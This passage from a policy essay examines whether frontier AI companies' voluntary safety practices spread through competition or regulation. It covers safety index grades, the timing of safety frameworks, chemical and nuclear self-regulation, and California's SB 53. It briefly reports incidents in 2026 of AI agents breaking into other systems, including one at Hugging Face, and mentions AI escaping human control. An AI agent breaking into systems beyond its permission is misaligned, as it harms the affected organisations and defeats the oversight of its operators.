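### Grades in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more companies than the accord. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, had seven outside experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. "Existential safety" in the table covers preparations for AI that could escape human control.

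| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Existential safety, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

Of the eight companies graded in both editions, one improved, three stayed the same and four got worse. The gap between the leaders and the others mostly widened, whereas it should have narrowed if the leaders were prompting the others to improve.

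Two editions are weak evidence of a trend, and the grades depend on the reviewers' views. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, so the reviewers had less evidence about them. Mistral objects that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add their own safeguards. The EU code also lets a company give its full framework to the European Commission and publish at most a summary, so Mistral may have done more than outsiders can see.

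### The race to the top

Dario Amodei's "race to the top" is a more hopeful theory, in which companies copy a competitor's responsible practices to avoid losing recruits. Amodei says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He also expects other companies to adopt safety methods once someone has published them. He compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because nobody organises it.

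Even if the theory is right, competition for recruits can only spread practices up to a certain cost. Suppose a company wants to hire 200 researchers a year, 5% of them choose their employer because of one safety practice, and each is worth $3 million to the company. The practice then brings in ten researchers, worth $30 million in total. Recruiting gives a competitor a reason to copy the practice if it costs less than that, but not to copy a six-month delay that costs billions.

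Amodei argues from his own experience of hiring thousands of people. His argument can be partly checked against the history of frontier safety policies, because Anthropic published the first one in September 2023 and the publication dates of the others are known.

| Period | New policies | What governments were doing |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to May 2024 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | The UK asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023 |
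| Summer 2024 | Magic, Naver | Companies had promised in Seoul to publish frameworks |
| Autumn 2024 to March 2025 | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, G42, xAI, Nvidia | The Seoul deadline fell in February 2025 |
| March to December 2025 | None, by METR's count | The EU finished its code and California passed a law |

Copying could best explain the first row. OpenAI published its policy three months after Anthropic, Google DeepMind followed five months after that, and all three compete for the same researchers. But DeepMind's policy appeared on 17 May 2024, four days before the announcement in Seoul. More than half of the twelve policies came out in the months before or just after the Seoul deadline, most of them in February 2025. If companies had published mainly to attract recruits, so many would not have needed to publish at the same time. The GovAI researchers counted thirteen organisations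 in October 2025 instead of twelve, but that doesn't change the pattern.

Anthropic's example may still have influenced other companies through governments. Under the Seoul commitments, companies agreed to set limits on risk and say what they would do if a model approached those limits, much as Anthropic's policy already did. A government can more easily ask for such a policy once a company has shown that it is possible. Anthropic doesn't deserve all the credit, because METR, then called ARC Evals, was promoting such policies at the same time.

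The same question arises with other practices that seem to have spread:

- Restricted release. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview. But Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, report that OpenAI did so at the US government's request, after the government had told Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- Outside evaluators. Anthropic promised to admit them in September 2026, and later that month the accord called for outside auditors at all six companies. Amodei cites the accord as similar to his own proposal. But OpenAI, Google and Meta had already let METR study their internal agents, and an auditor hired under the accord may get much less access than METR has at Anthropic.
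- Reports of agents that break into other systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed such incidents in 2026. Each may have felt safer reporting once another had done so, but a company also has a reason to report a break-in before the victim does.
- Stronger safeguards against biological weapons. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, and several other companies added safeguards that year. This is perhaps the best case for copying, because the safeguards cost money and no government had set a deadline. But the companies' models were also reaching similar abilities at about the same time, and their own policies called for precautions.

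Companies often face a government deadline, a shared danger and a competitor's example at the same time, so none of these cases proves or refutes the theory. The clearest examples of copying involve steps that take little effort. For example, Anthropic published its perplexity scores soon after OpenAI did.

Publicity from rankings has probably had a small effect. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that companies discuss its index internally and that more than half now answer its survey, up from almost none at first. Meta moved from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed framework. But the four companies that ignored the survey also have the four lowest scores, so publicity seems to have the least effect on the companies that most need to improve.

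### Practices that did not spread

Recruits don't reliably reward careful companies, or every large developer would by now have a respectable safety team. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful one at xAI, which hires from the same pool as OpenAI and Anthropic. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral had not published full safety frameworks by June 2026, almost three years after Anthropic published its first. As far as outsiders can tell, security for model weights has also spread slowly. It's expensive, and recruits and customers can't easily judge it.

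According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause when their models came close to a danger threshold, and some now make restraint depend on what competitors do. All four also once banned military uses of their models but gradually dropped those bans between 2024 and 2026.

A weaker standard can spread as easily as a stronger one. Anthropic gave itself a broad exception for cases where competitors act recklessly in October 2024, and OpenAI adopted a similar clause six months later. The timing is about as consistent with copying as the spread of the first safety policies is. It is also consistent with the simpler explanation that both companies faced the same competitive pressure. The reviewers told Anthropic to restore its pause commitment, but the company has kept its new policy.

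The institute instead attributes the recent improvements to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the EU. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as those deadlines neared, but the reviewers found that some lacked measurable thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who can stop a release.

### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

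Two older industries each tried to regulate themselves after a disaster, and researchers have measured the results. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies feared strict new laws, and in 1988 their trade association made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, safety and openness with their neighbours. At first no outsider inspected them, and the association didn't expel those that failed to comply.

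King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. They used the toxic emissions that plants must report to the US government, adjusted for each plant's size and the kind of chemicals it made. Companies that polluted more for their size were more likely to join, and after the programme started, members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) compared similar plants and estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%.

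The likely explanation is that members could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work. The public couldn't distinguish clean members from dirty ones, so the dirty ones had the most to gain from joining. The programme may still have helped to prevent accidents, which emissions don't measure. But the results are a warning about any promise that outsiders can't check, including most of the 2023 commitments.

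The American nuclear industry did much better. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, every company that ran a nuclear plant joined the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. About every two years, an institute team that includes engineers from other companies inspects and rates each plant. The chief executives learn one another's ratings at an annual meeting, which embarrasses those with the lowest ratings. A poor rating can also raise a plant's insurance premium.

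By the industry's own figures, a typical American reactor had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s and none by 2010. The inspections don't account for all of the improvement, because the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission also became stricter after the accident. Operators also had a commercial reason to improve, since a reactor earns nothing while shut down.

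The two bodies reinforced each other, and the institute's peer pressure worked much better once the commission had shown that it would close a plant. In 1987 the commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute had criticised the plant for years without much success. After the shutdown, it sent the owner's board a scathing letter, and the company's top executives soon left.

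| Condition | Responsible Care in its first decade | Nuclear inspections | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders inspect each member | No | Yes | At a few companies, with more to come under the accord |
| Members see how they compare | No | Yes | Hardly, because METR has avoided comparisons |
| Poor performers pay for it | No | Yes, through insurance and the regulator | Partly, through EU fines and lawsuits |
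| One member's accident hurts all | Yes | Yes | To some extent |
| Members gain by cutting corners | Yes | Little, since most had local monopolies | Yes |
| Every important company belongs | No | Yes | No |

As with the nuclear companies, a disaster at one AI developer could bring strict laws for all of them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as Washington's answer to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far, and some of the six signatories had caused none of those failures. But a smaller failure at one AI developer can help its competitors win customers, which could hardly happen when power companies had local monopolies.

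The biggest difference is that no nuclear plant in the United States could stay outside the system, whereas AI developers in China and American developers that choose not to sign can. An AI inspection body could start with the six signatories and would probably reduce accidents among them, because each company can lower its own share of that risk. It would reduce misuse much less as long as attackers can use a model from a company that hasn't joined.

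### How California turned promises into duties

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The strictest duties apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a group that includes the leading American companies.

| Subject | Earlier voluntary promise | Duty of large developers under SB 53 |
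|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish one (Seoul) | Publish one, follow it and review it every year |
| Changes to the framework | Allowed at any time | Allowed, but the company must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days |
| New models | Report abilities, limits and test results (White House, 2023) | Publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risk |
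| Incidents | Work towards sharing information (White House, 2023) | Report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Models used inside the company | None | Send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks |

The law also protects employees who report a catastrophic danger, and the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. For a company that takes in $50 billion a year, that is about ten minutes' revenue. The bad publicity from a lawsuit, and the documents that the court makes public, may hurt the company more than the penalty.

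SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety. A company breaks the law if it ignores its own framework, but not if the framework is weak, so the law gives companies a reason to promise less. They can also keep more ambitious promises in a separate document. In December 2025 Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate voluntary policy. The law also defines critical incidents narrowly. Several categories require a death or injury, so the break-in at Hugging Face might not have counted.

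Even so, the law removes part of the disadvantage of being careful. Before 2026, a developer that published a framework took on a burden its competitors could avoid. Now all large American developers must publish one, and a company that quietly stops following its framework risks a lawsuit as well as criticism.

Congress is considering stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to organise tests of advanced models, with power for the government to block dangerous ones. None of the three would override stronger state laws. One, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any release. That requirement would bind companies that ignore voluntary promises as well as those that keep them, although a foreign developer could still publish a model's weights online.
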